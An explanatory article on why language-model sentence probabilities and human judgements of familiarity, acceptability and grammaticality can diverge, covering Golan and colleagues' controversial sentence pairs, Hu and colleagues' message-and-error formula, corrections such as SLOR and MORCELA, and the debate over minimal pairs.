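# When language models and people disagree about whether a sentence is familiar, and how to find the cause

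## What it means for a sentence to be familiar

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to any piece of text. Developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. Combining its predictions over a whole sentence gives a measure of how expected the sentence is. People make a seemingly similar judgement, called a familiarity judgement, when they say whether they have met a sentence or would expect to meet it. Researchers often use the model's measure to predict people's judgements, which often works but sometimes fails badly.

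In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed ten people two sentences, "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope." and "You can reach his stories on an instant." They asked which one each person would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. All ten chose the second. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave the first a higher probability, at −40.45 on a logarithmic scale against −64.92 for the second (closer to zero means more probable). The pair was among GPT-2's worst failures and came from an algorithm that swaps words until two models disagree, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary text. GPT-2 still matched people's judgments better than the other eight models tested.

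### Five questions in one

"Is this sentence familiar?" can mean at least five things, and researchers can easily ask people about one while measuring another in the model.

In the narrowest sense, a sentence is familiar to a person who has met that exact sentence before. Whether they have is a matter of fact, even if nobody remembers. Most ordinary sentences are unfamiliar in this sense. Few readers will have seen "I like my password manager for this reason", which comes from the real text that Golan and colleagues used, but nobody would find it odd. It is familiar in a looser sense, because a person would expect to meet such a sentence. The ten people in the antelope experiment had to judge this looser kind of familiarity.

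Acceptability is a separate measure, based on speakers' ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. Lappin (2026) stresses in a research survey, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, that acceptability comes in degrees. Ratings also move towards the middle of the scale when people read a sentence after a passage of other text, so bad sentences seem a little better and good ones a little worse.

Grammaticality, meaning whether a sentence follows the rules of the language, is for Lappin a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly. The standard example of how far it can part from expectation is Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". As Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out, the string was very improbable when Chomsky coined it, yet people feel that it is grammatical in a way that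 "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. (It has since become so famous that many linguists would now recognise it word for word, which makes it familiar in the narrowest sense and still nonsense.)

That leaves plausibility, or whether what the sentence says is likely in the world. "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" is grammatical and sounds natural, but Palembang is in Indonesia. The example comes from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025). *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* distinguishes familiarity from truth, and defines it as the likelihood that a model encountered related claims or names during training. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is familiar because a popular cartoon is set there, though no such city exists. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is unfamiliar because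 the researchers generated both names to be new. They had to estimate familiarity from how they built the sentences because they had no access to the models' training text.

A familiarity judgement concerns only the first two of these questions, but the others still affect it and one another. For example, Hu and colleagues note that acceptability ratings vary with both grammar and plausibility.

### How people recognise sentences

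Two classic experiments suggest that people mostly have no stored copy of what they have read or heard, and so usually can't settle the narrowest question by checking a sentence against one.

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 24 recorded passages to 96 listeners. After each passage, the listeners heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. *The constructive process of memory for sentences and pictures* (Pezdek, 1975) describes three kinds of change: a switch between active and passive voice, another change of form that kept the meaning, and a change of meaning. The test sentence came either immediately after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. With no delay, listeners did well on every kind of change. After 80 syllables, under half a minute of speech, they were close to guessing when only the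 form had changed, but they still caught most changes of meaning.

People remember the meaning of ordinary prose after they have forgotten its wording. They remember the wording of verse over the same delays, possibly because metre and rhyme help preserve it.

In 1971, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks ran an experiment using complex ideas that each combined four simple ones, for example that there were ants in the kitchen, that they ate some jelly, that the jelly was sweet, and that it had been on the table. Participants heard sentences that expressed one, two or three of these simple ideas, mixed in with sentences from other sets, but never one that expressed all four. They then took a recognition test and rated their confidence in each answer. According to the original abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces alongside its own version of the experiment, people were most confident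 of "recognizing" the sentences that expressed the complete idea, even though these held more information than any sentence they had heard. One example was "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table".

James, Hillinger and Murphy (1977), in *The effects of complexity on confidence ratings in linguistic integration*, reran the experiment with the same complex ideas, but warned their sixteen students that a difficult test was coming and urged them to memorise every sentence word for word. This time some students heard the four-idea sentences, so the researchers could compare answers to the same kind of sentence when it had been heard before and when it was new.

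| Simple ideas in the test sentence | Called "old" when heard before | Called "old" when never heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 55% | 30% |
| Two | 67% | 55% |
| Three | 81% | 64% |
| Four | 75% | 72% |

People were almost equally likely to call the fullest sentences "old" whether or not they had heard them. Sixteen students is a small group, but an earlier experiment in the same paper, with new sentences and no warning about a test, also found that "old" answers became more common as the sentences got fuller. When people in that earlier experiment wrongly called a concrete four-idea sentence old, they rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 when they were right. James and colleagues objected that Bransford and Franks had averaged confidence ratings for "old" answers, counted as positive numbers, with those for "new" answers, counted as negative numbers. This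 made confidence seem to climb steeply with each added idea, when it was mainly the chance of answering "old" that climbed.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Bransford and Franks concluded that people merge related sentences into a single idea and compare new sentences with that. James and Hillinger (1977) replied in *The role of confusion in the semantic integration paradigm* that the sentences are so alike that one could predict the results without assuming any merging. But not every new sentence sounds old, since people firmly rejected sentences that combined simple ideas from unrelated sets when James and colleagues tested them.

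Knowledge from outside the experiment has a similar effect. Pezdek describes work by Sulin and Dooling, who gave people short biographies that were the same except for the subject's name. Some were told the subject was a famous person, such as Helen Keller, and others that it was an invented one, such as Carol Harris. Those given the famous name "recognised" more sentences that were not in the passage, particularly sentences close to its theme.

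When someone says of a sentence "I have seen this before", they are mostly reporting that its meaning fits something they remember. People's answers are therefore a fallible measure to compare a model against, at least when the question is about exact sentences.

### What a language model has instead

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2, for instance, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". The splits come from a compression method that depends on how often characters occur together, so they need not match units a linguist would recognize.

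At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur, each one given everything before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

(Kiegeland and colleagues include a final factor for the text ending where it does, which the example below leaves out.) These products quickly become very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, and the log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens. A token's surprisal is its log-probability with the sign flipped, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal.

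Here is how this works for "The dog barked." The probabilities are invented. The logarithms are natural ones, which makes the unit the nat.

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Log-probability | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 | 3.00 |
| dog | 0.01 | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| barked | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.91 |
| . | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.92 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.000004, so the log-probability of the sentence is about −12.43. This is a normal sentence, but almost any particular sentence is improbable because someone could have written so many others. A sentence's log-probability is therefore only meaningful when compared with another sentence's. If "meowed" replaces "barked", with a probability of 0.00002, and the full stop keeps its 0.40, the surprisal at the third token rises from 3.91 to 10.82 and the sentence's log-probability falls to about −19.34.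 The whole difference comes from one token, and a token-by-token test can find it.

Entropy describes the prediction before the next token arrives. It measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it equals the surprisal the model's own prediction implies on average:

entropy = −Σ p × log p, summed over all possible next tokens

Suppose the model allows only four continuations after "The dog barked": a full stop at 0.40, "at" at 0.30, "and" at 0.20 and "loudly" at 0.10. The entropy is then 1.28 nats. If the full stop had 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17 nats. Surprisal can still be high when entropy is this low. In the second case, "loudly" would have a surprisal of 4.61 nats.

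A sentence that was nowhere in the training text can still score very well if its parts follow one another in ways that were common there, so a high score doesn't show that the model was trained on that sentence. The score also doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. Hu and colleagues note that a language model gives every string a probability above zero, even an ungrammatical one, so anyone who wants a verdict has to choose a cut-off or compare two sentences. One could instead ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical, but Hu and colleagues argue that this also tests other abilities, since a model that was never trained on the word "grammatical" could have learned the same grammar and be unable to answer.

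Models can also use exact wording for longer than people can. Sachs's listeners forgot the exact wording of a sentence within half a minute, while a current model can still draw on the exact tokens of a long passage when it processes the end. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that this is why such models now beat people on most linguistic tasks.

### Wrong patterns and wrong verdicts

The probabilities come from regularities in the training text. A recognition pattern is a regularity learned in training that makes a model treat some text as expected or known. Most recognition patterns are useful. For example, "pepper" often does follow "salt and". But a regularity can also hold in the training text by accident. If nearly all the recipes in a model's training text came from one baking website that ended each of them with "Happy baking!", the model could learn to expect those words after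 any recipe and give them a high probability even after instructions for grilling a fish. A wrong learned pattern is a recognition pattern like this one, which held in the training text by accident and misleads the model where it does not hold.

Without looking inside the model, we can see two kinds of disagreement between it and people. One is a false acceptance, in which the model scores a sentence as normal but people reject it, as with the beheaded antelope.

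In a false rejection, the model scores a sentence as odd but people accept it. Golan and colleagues also report a case of this, this time with both sentences taken from real text. All ten people who saw the pair thought "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" was more likely to turn up than "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 scored the rust sentence lower, at −50.72 compared with −32.26, which put it in the lower half of natural sentences. GPT-2 even scored it as less expected than the sentence about the antelope, although both are eight words long.

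Vernon Roche is a character in the *Witcher* video games. GPT-2's training text may well have contained his name many times, while the ten participants may never have heard of him. If so, the model's number could reflect correct statistics that the people lacked. A disagreement can come from a wrong pattern the model learned, but also from correct statistics like these, a flawed measure or human error.

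## Why sentence probability and human judgement need not agree

Even a model that predicted text perfectly would disagree with people about some sentences. A sentence's probability depends both on whether it is well formed and on how often people have reason to express its meaning. People can largely separate these factors when they judge a sentence, but a probability combines them in one number. Hu and colleagues expressed this as a formula, drew three predictions from it and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese.

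### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues picture text as the result of two steps. A writer has a message to express, and then puts it into words, either following the grammar or making some error. A reader sees only the words. To get the probability of a string of words, one therefore has to add up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that a writer wants to express m, P(g | m) is the probability of that value of g when they express it, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then write exactly the string s.

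To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They therefore treat the choice between "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as part of the message, even though both sentences describe the same event. A string is then grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and an ungrammatical string can only result from an error.

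They also assume that errors are rare, about equally rare for all messages, and usually small. Each error has a probability of about ε, and the writer could make any of K different errors at each step, so one particular error has a probability of about ε/K. If it takes d errors to get from the correct wording of message m to the string s, that message adds roughly this much to the probability of s:

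P(m) × (1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d

Each further error multiplies the probability by ε/K. For example, if ε = 0.01 and K = 10, one error makes a string 1,000 times less probable and two errors make it a million times less probable.

For a grammatical string, the message that it correctly expresses usually contributes far more than all the others. For an ungrammatical string, most of the probability comes from messages whose correct wording is nearby. On a logarithmic scale this gives two approximations, where m is the message most likely to lie behind the string:

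log P(grammatical string) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical string) ≈ log P(m) − d × log(K/ε)

So a string with one error will outscore a grammatical one whenever its message is more than K/ε times as probable (1,000 times with the numbers above). Differences of that size between messages are common. GPT-2 gave the sentence about Vernon Roche a probability about 100 million times higher than the one about rust, though both are grammatical.

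### Moons and Cordelia

Hu and colleagues illustrate the formula with the eight strings made by choosing "The" or "A", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. Because Earth has one moon, people have reason to mention the moon much more often than several moons. Suppose that the message about one particular moon is 5,000 times as probable as the message about several, and that an error divides a string's probability by 1,000, as before.

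| String | Probability of its likeliest message | Errors | Probability of the string | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The moon emerges | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 1 in 10 million | −16.1 |
| The moon emerge | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | −23.0 |
| The moons emerge | 1 in 50 billion | 0 | 1 in 50 billion | −24.6 |

The ungrammatical string "The moon emerge" is five times as probable as "The moons emerge". GPT-2 ranks the two the same way, with a higher surprisal for "The moons emerge". Grammar still has an effect, since the three grammatical strings have a lower average surprisal than the other five, but strings about one moon also tend to have a lower surprisal than strings about several.

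If messages about several moons are that rare, a perfect predictor would rank these two sentences the same way the model does. Anyone who asked people which sentence is better English would still record a false acceptance, and might look for a wrong pattern that the model had learned.

Names have the same effect. A well-calibrated model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because far more messages are about a man than about someone called Cordelia. Adding "herself" to each sentence gives "He went to the store herself" and "Cordelia went to the store herself". The first is now ungrammatical, but its probability may still be higher because it began with such an advantage. Hu and colleagues argue that this ranking doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to learn the difference in grammar, since the probabilities also depend on how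 common each message is.

The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect and otherwise mean nearly the same thing. Hu and colleagues define it as one sentence that correctly expresses a message and another that most likely came from the same message through a single error. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" fit this definition well. Because the message is the same, its term cancels when we compare the two probabilities, leaving only the effect of the error.

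Changing a single word doesn't guarantee a good minimal pair. Among the moon strings, seven pairs consist of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string one edit apart, and Hu and colleagues count all seven as minimal pairs. One is "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which GPT-2 ranks the wrong way round. This pair fits poorly with their own condition about meaning, because someone who writes "The moon emerge" probably meant "The moon emerges". Researchers who build test sentences by swapping one token can easily change the message without noticing.

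Length makes some disagreements unavoidable. Suppose a model gives an ungrammatical string a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most a billion strings can be at least that probable. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but at most a billion of them must have a lower probability than the ungrammatical string.

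This reasoning does not explain every failure. "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" contains several errors, and people rarely have occasion to say anything like it, so both terms of the formula should lower its probability. "You can reach his stories on an instant" is also odd, but its only obvious error is "on" for "in". A perfect predictor should have ranked these two sentences as the ten participants did, so GPT-2's ranking needs another explanation.

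### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B. For Chinese, they used two smaller models from the same families.

On the researchers' account, a sentence's probability depends mostly on its message, so the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together. If probability depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would get about the same tiny probability. The log-probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. This is fairly weak evidence for the account, though, because the sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words and are about equally long. Even a crude model based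 only on word frequency would give them similar scores.

The second prediction brings in people. Hu and colleagues assume that an acceptability rating depends on the same two things as the log-probability, but with different weights:

acceptability ≈ w₁ × log P(m) − w₂ × d × log(K/ε)

In a model's log-probability, both weights are 1. If people give less weight to how common the message is, they will disagree with even a perfect model about sentences with different messages. Within a minimal pair, the message term cancels for both the model and people, so a bigger drop in log-probability should go with a bigger drop in people's ratings.

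To test this, the researchers used existing ratings from speakers who had judged each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. In some of the published pairs, the two sentences had almost nothing in common. One pair matched a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

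Differences in rating correlated with differences in log-probability in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs that were less alike in meaning, as predicted, but Hu and colleagues found no clear sign of this in Chinese. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how alike they were, that Chinese speakers may weigh slightly different things, or that the model used to compare meanings was poor. The Chinese set also had only 213 pairs before exclusions, compared with 1,883 in English, so it was a much weaker test.

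Their third prediction is about unpaired sentences. Chomsky wrote in 1957 that if one ranked strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. The formula gives a reason for this, because a grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one unless the second has a message probable enough to make up for its errors. How often that happens depends on how widely the probabilities of messages vary. Suppose the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 nats, and one error lowers a sentence's log-probability by 6.9 nats (the same factor of 1,000 as before). A random grammatical sentence would then outscore a random sentence with one error 69% of the time, or 84% of the time if the standard deviation were 5 nats.

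Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of five English datasets and scored them in five ways with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. The AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random good sentence above a random bad one, never exceeded 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers compared the two sentences of each minimal pair directly, the models gave the grammatical one a higher score about 80% of the time.

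This prediction was tested only in English and would have been hard to refute. A model that had learned no grammar would also give good and bad sentences overlapping probabilities, so the overlap alone can't show that a model has learned grammar. It does show that sorting single sentences into good and bad by their probability will produce many mistakes.

Hu and colleagues find the overlap puzzling in one respect, because these models nearly always write grammatical text. The formula suggests an answer. If errors are rare, all the ungrammatical strings together have a probability of only about ε, so a model that picks text according to its probabilities will seldom produce one. But a particular ungrammatical string can still be more probable than a particular grammatical one.

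### Correcting for length and rare words

Sentences with different messages also tend to differ in length and in how rare their words are. Both lower the log-probability without making a sentence much worse to a human ear, so researchers often try to remove their effect. The simplest correction is the mean log-probability, which divides by the number of tokens N:

mean log-probability = log P(s) / N

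It stops long sentences from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens. It does nothing for rare words, which SLOR (the syntactic log-odds ratio) also corrects for:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log P_u(s)) / N

P_u(s) is the probability the sentence would have if each token occurred at its overall frequency, regardless of context. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much the preceding words raise each token's probability above that frequency, averaged over the sentence.

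The earlier example "The dog barked." had a log-probability of −12.43 over four tokens. We assume overall frequencies of 0.05 for both "The" and the full stop, 0.0002 for "dog" and 0.00001 for "barked". The probability of "dog" after "The" is 0.01, which is 50 times its overall frequency. We then replace "dog" with "borzoi", a rare breed, and treat it as a single token. We assume that "borzoi" is 10,000 times rarer than "dog", both overall and after "The", and that everything else stays the same.

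| Score | The dog barked. | The borzoi barked. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability | −12.43 | −21.64 |
| Mean log-probability | −3.11 | −5.41 |
| SLOR | 3.40 | 3.40 |

In both sentences, the context makes each word 50 times as probable as usual, so SLOR gives them the same score, and most speakers would also judge them equally good. In Hu and colleagues' test on unpaired sentences, mean log-probability and SLOR separated good sentences from bad ones better than the other three scores did, though still not well.

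No correction has worked best everywhere. Lappin reports that SLOR did best in 2017 work with an older kind of neural network, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53. Three years later, with the newer models BERT and XLNet, the best results (0.70 to 0.74) came from PenLP, which divides the log-probability by ((5 + N)/6)^0.8. PenLP corrects for length less strongly than dividing by N does, and it ignores word frequency. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed poorly with the models tested there. Golan and colleagues found that accounting for the number of tokens improved the prediction of people's choices by only 0.95% on average, perhaps because their sentences were already so similar in length.

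Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, asked whether a single correction could suit all models. SLOR subtracts the whole of the frequency term and divides by length, whatever the model. They replaced these fixed choices with two adjustable numbers, β and γ, and called the result MORCELA:

MORCELA = (log P(s) − β × log P_u(s) + γ) / N

With β = 1 and γ = 0 this is SLOR. A smaller β corrects less for rare words, and a positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. The researchers fitted β and γ separately for each model, using human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. For example, people rated "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" well above average and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" well below. The models came from the Pythia and OPT families and ranged in size from tiny to 30 billion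 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

For every model the best β was below 1 and, at least in the Pythia family, the best γ was above 0, so SLOR overcorrected for both frequency and length. Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency, though all still needed a good deal. Tjuatja and colleagues traced this to larger models being better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but much less so in a chemistry article, and a model that can predict the name from that context needs less correction for its rarity.

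For two of the bigger Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with human ratings was 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than raw log-probability's. Most of the improvement came from γ, while adjusting β alone achieved little or nothing. The researchers split the raters into two groups and correlated their averages to estimate a noise ceiling of 0.86, and the two models remained about 0.2 below it. Some of the apparent disagreement between models and people therefore comes from using the wrong correction, but much of it remains after a better one. MORCELA also needs human ratings to set β and γ, and the values found here may not apply to other languages or other kinds of sentence.

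A model that predicts rare words better doesn't always match people better. Tjuatja and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models predict people's reading times less well, apparently because they are too good at predicting rare words. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that mainstream models are becoming less useful for studying human prediction. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of three small models, about the size of GPT-2, with the words people supplied to finish sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Even these models matched people less well on the less common answers, although this may be partly because few people gave each of those answers.

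Whether to correct for frequency depends on what people were asked to judge. These corrections are meant for acceptability judgements, which a rare word or an unusual message should barely affect. But someone judging familiarity, by saying which of two sentences they would be more likely to meet, is judging probability. "The borzoi barked" is less likely to turn up than "The dog barked", and SLOR would remove that difference. For familiarity, disagreement is more likely to arise because what a person has read and heard differs from the model's training data, as may have happened with Vernon Roche.

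### The dispute over minimal pairs

Some linguists reject minimal pairs altogether, arguing that people can judge a sentence on its own. The dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether individual sentences were grammatically correct. The models did only slightly better than chance, gave different answers when asked again, and tended to say yes. Eighty people who did the same task were mostly right and consistent.

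In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the task also tested whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the two probabilities. The two GPT-3 models now scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, which stacks clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People did no better on those sentences, getting 47.1% correct. People agreed more with the model's ranking when the gap in surprisal within a pair was bigger. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67, which are negative because people accept less surprising sentences more often.

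The letter also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Others accepted "themselves" for a single person, as many English speakers do. Some of the apparent human errors were probably differences between speakers.

In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) called this a double standard, because it judged people on single sentences and models on pairs. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, they argued, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad. In 13 other models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the best possible cut-off classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. In the two GPT-3 models, the best cut-off classified 58% and 60% correctly, hardly better than those models' answers when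 asked directly. They also suggested that models may succeed with pairs simply because the well-formed sentences are more common in the training text.

Hu and colleagues' formula is in large part a reply to the claim that a model lacks grammatical knowledge if no probability cut-off separates good sentences from bad ones. If probability depends on both message and grammar, no cut-off will work well, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. They also reject the idea that a fair comparison must give models and people the same test, just as one shouldn't judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This answers the claim but doesn't make the cut-off any better. Anyone who uses raw surprisal to decide whether a single sentence is normal should expect an error rate of around 40% on sentences like those Leivada and colleagues tested.

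The explanation from training text is harder to rule out. In Hu and colleagues' formula, grammatical sentences are more probable because people produce them more often. A higher score within a pair therefore can't show by itself whether the model has learned a rule or only which word sequences are common. Pairs with implausible meanings help a little to distinguish the two, because the model is less likely to have seen anything close to them. Hu and colleagues included 67,000 such pairs, and their log-probabilities followed the same pattern.

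The linguist Roni Katzir (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, arguing that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models because any judgement they make rests on likelihood. A later lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (Katzir, 2026), gave examples of sentences that are likely and grammatical, likely but ungrammatical, unlikely but grammatical, and neither likely nor grammatical.

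| Example | Likely? | Grammatical? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim danced | Yes | Yes |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | Yes | No |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | No | Yes |
| The a dog saw | No | No |

People often write "the key to the cabinets are" because the plural "cabinets" stands next to the verb. But Katzir points out that they will often correct the mistake if they can reread the sentence. They know the rule and slipped in applying it, whereas a model's error, in Katzir's view, shows that its knowledge is wrong. In April 2023 Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is common but doesn't agree with "duck". Katzir accepted that later models might get such examples right, and based the argument on the principle that a model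 can use only likelihood.

A language model outputs probabilities, which Hu and colleagues agree are not the same as grammaticality. But the model could represent grammaticality separately in the internal calculations that produce those probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models do this to some extent. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal state identified ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did.

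## Experiments that set model scores against human judgements

Models and people rarely disagree about most ordinary sentences, so Golan and colleagues, the source of the beheaded antelope and Vernon Roche examples, searched for sentences on which two models disagreed. They then used people's judgements to decide which model was right.

One hundred native English speakers in the United States saw two eight-word sentences at a time, chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing, and said how confident they were. The instructions explained that "I should drink some water before we go" is more probable than a sentence about puppies riding on horses, because people drink water more often, and that a grammatical mistake makes a sentence less likely to turn up. Participants therefore had to consider both the message and the errors, which both affect a sentence's probability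 in Hu and colleagues' formula.

The nine models covered about as wide a range as existed at the time. Two, the 2-gram and 3-gram models, only count how often each run of two or three words occurs. Two were recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The other five, BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2, were transformers, the design behind today's language models. None of the designs is newer than 2020.

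### Why random pairs hid the differences

The researchers first paired sentences at random from Reddit comments. All nine models, even the 2-gram model, predicted people's choices on these 90 pairs better than chance, with no significant differences between them. The models were hard to tell apart because any two picked the same sentence 84.5% of the time on average, and when two models make the same choice, people's answers can't show which one predicts better.

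No model did significantly worse than the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how far people agree with one another. If seven of ten people choose the first sentence of a pair, no single prediction can match more than 70% of their choices. Golan and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the ceiling by predicting each participant's choice from the majority vote of the nine others who saw the same pair, and an upper bound by including the participant's own vote. On this evidence alone, one could have concluded that a table of two-word frequencies judges sentences about as well as people do.

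### Pairs built to divide the models

To find more revealing pairs, the researchers scored 231,725 Reddit sentences with every model and ranked them separately for each. They then searched for controversial sentence pairs, in which one model ranks the first sentence in its top half and the second as low as possible, while another model does the opposite. They chose 360 such pairs, ten for each of the 36 possible combinations of two models.

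Real sentences only go so far, so they also built new ones word by word. The procedure starts from a natural sentence n and changes it into a new sentence s that solves this problem:

minimise log p(s | model A), while keeping log p(s | model B) ≥ log p(n | model B)

At each step, the algorithm picks one of the eight positions and searches a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most lowers the sentence's probability under model A. It may not use a word that would make the sentence less probable under model B than the original sentence was. For the slower models, it tries only a shortlist of words. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row. The researchers then ran it again from the same starting sentence with the two models' roles swapped.

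One experiment started with the sentence "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". Changing its words to lower its probability under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Lowering its probability under ELECTRA but not under GPT-2 produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which is odd but much closer to something a person might write.

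These pairs separated the models clearly. On the controversial pairs of real sentences, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people best and the 2-gram model worst, and six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling. When both sentences were artificial, the three weakest models did far worse than chance, and only GPT-2 was not significantly below the ceiling. Across all the trials, even GPT-2 fell short of the ceiling.

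### People preferred the originals

The most informative trials paired a natural sentence with an altered version that a model scored at least as high. If the model ranked sentences as people do, people would have chosen the altered version at least half the time. For all nine models, people chose it less than half the time, so every model predicted their choices in these trials worse than chance.

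| Sentence | GPT-2 log-probability | 2-gram log-probability | People choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I always cover for him and make excuses. | −36.46 | −106.95 | 10 |
| We either wish for it or ourselves do. | −36.15 | −122.28 | 0 |

Here the 2-gram model predicted people's choices better than GPT-2 did. Across all the trials where the algorithm had altered a sentence to lower its probability under the 2-gram model without lowering it under GPT-2, people chose the altered sentence only 22% of the time.

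That doesn't make the 2-gram model a better judge. People disliked nearly all the altered sentences, so whichever model was assigned to reject them would look good. The scores also make GPT-2's error look more decisive than it was. The two log-probabilities in the table differ by only 0.31, so GPT-2 in effect rated the sentences about equally likely, but the scoring counted this as a preference for the altered one. Still, if GPT-2 were right, people should have split roughly evenly, and all ten chose the original.

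Not every failure involved broken grammar. RoBERTa gave "This is why I will never kiss boys" a very slightly higher log probability than "This is why I will never understand boys" (−46.75 against −46.88), but all ten participants thought the second was more likely to turn up. Both sentences are grammatical, so the disagreement must be about what people tend to say.

Golan and colleagues used an algorithm to search for each model's weak points. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) instead had BERT generate the sentences. Many thousands of times, they hid one random token and had BERT fill it in, so that the text gradually came to reflect BERT's own expectations. The frequencies of words and grammatical structures in the resulting sentences closely matched those in BERT's training text. People still found some of the sentences unnatural,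 including "The newspaper is published weekly and biannually" and "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters". So a model can make false acceptances even when nobody is searching for its errors.

### Whether newer models agree better

The newest model in Golan and colleagues' study was three years old when the final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2023. Stronger models might well have narrowed the gap between model scores and human judgements, as the researchers suggested.

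*Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) used a similar design with newer models, but studied only word order. The researchers asked 126 native speakers to compare 500 pairs of sentences, rating on a seven-point scale how much more natural one sounded than the other. The models included Llama-3, Mistral and OLMo as well as GPT-2. The GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models agreed with people best, so the newer models were not consistently closer to people. However, the researchers did not choose the pairs to make the models disagree, which matters a lot, as we have seen.

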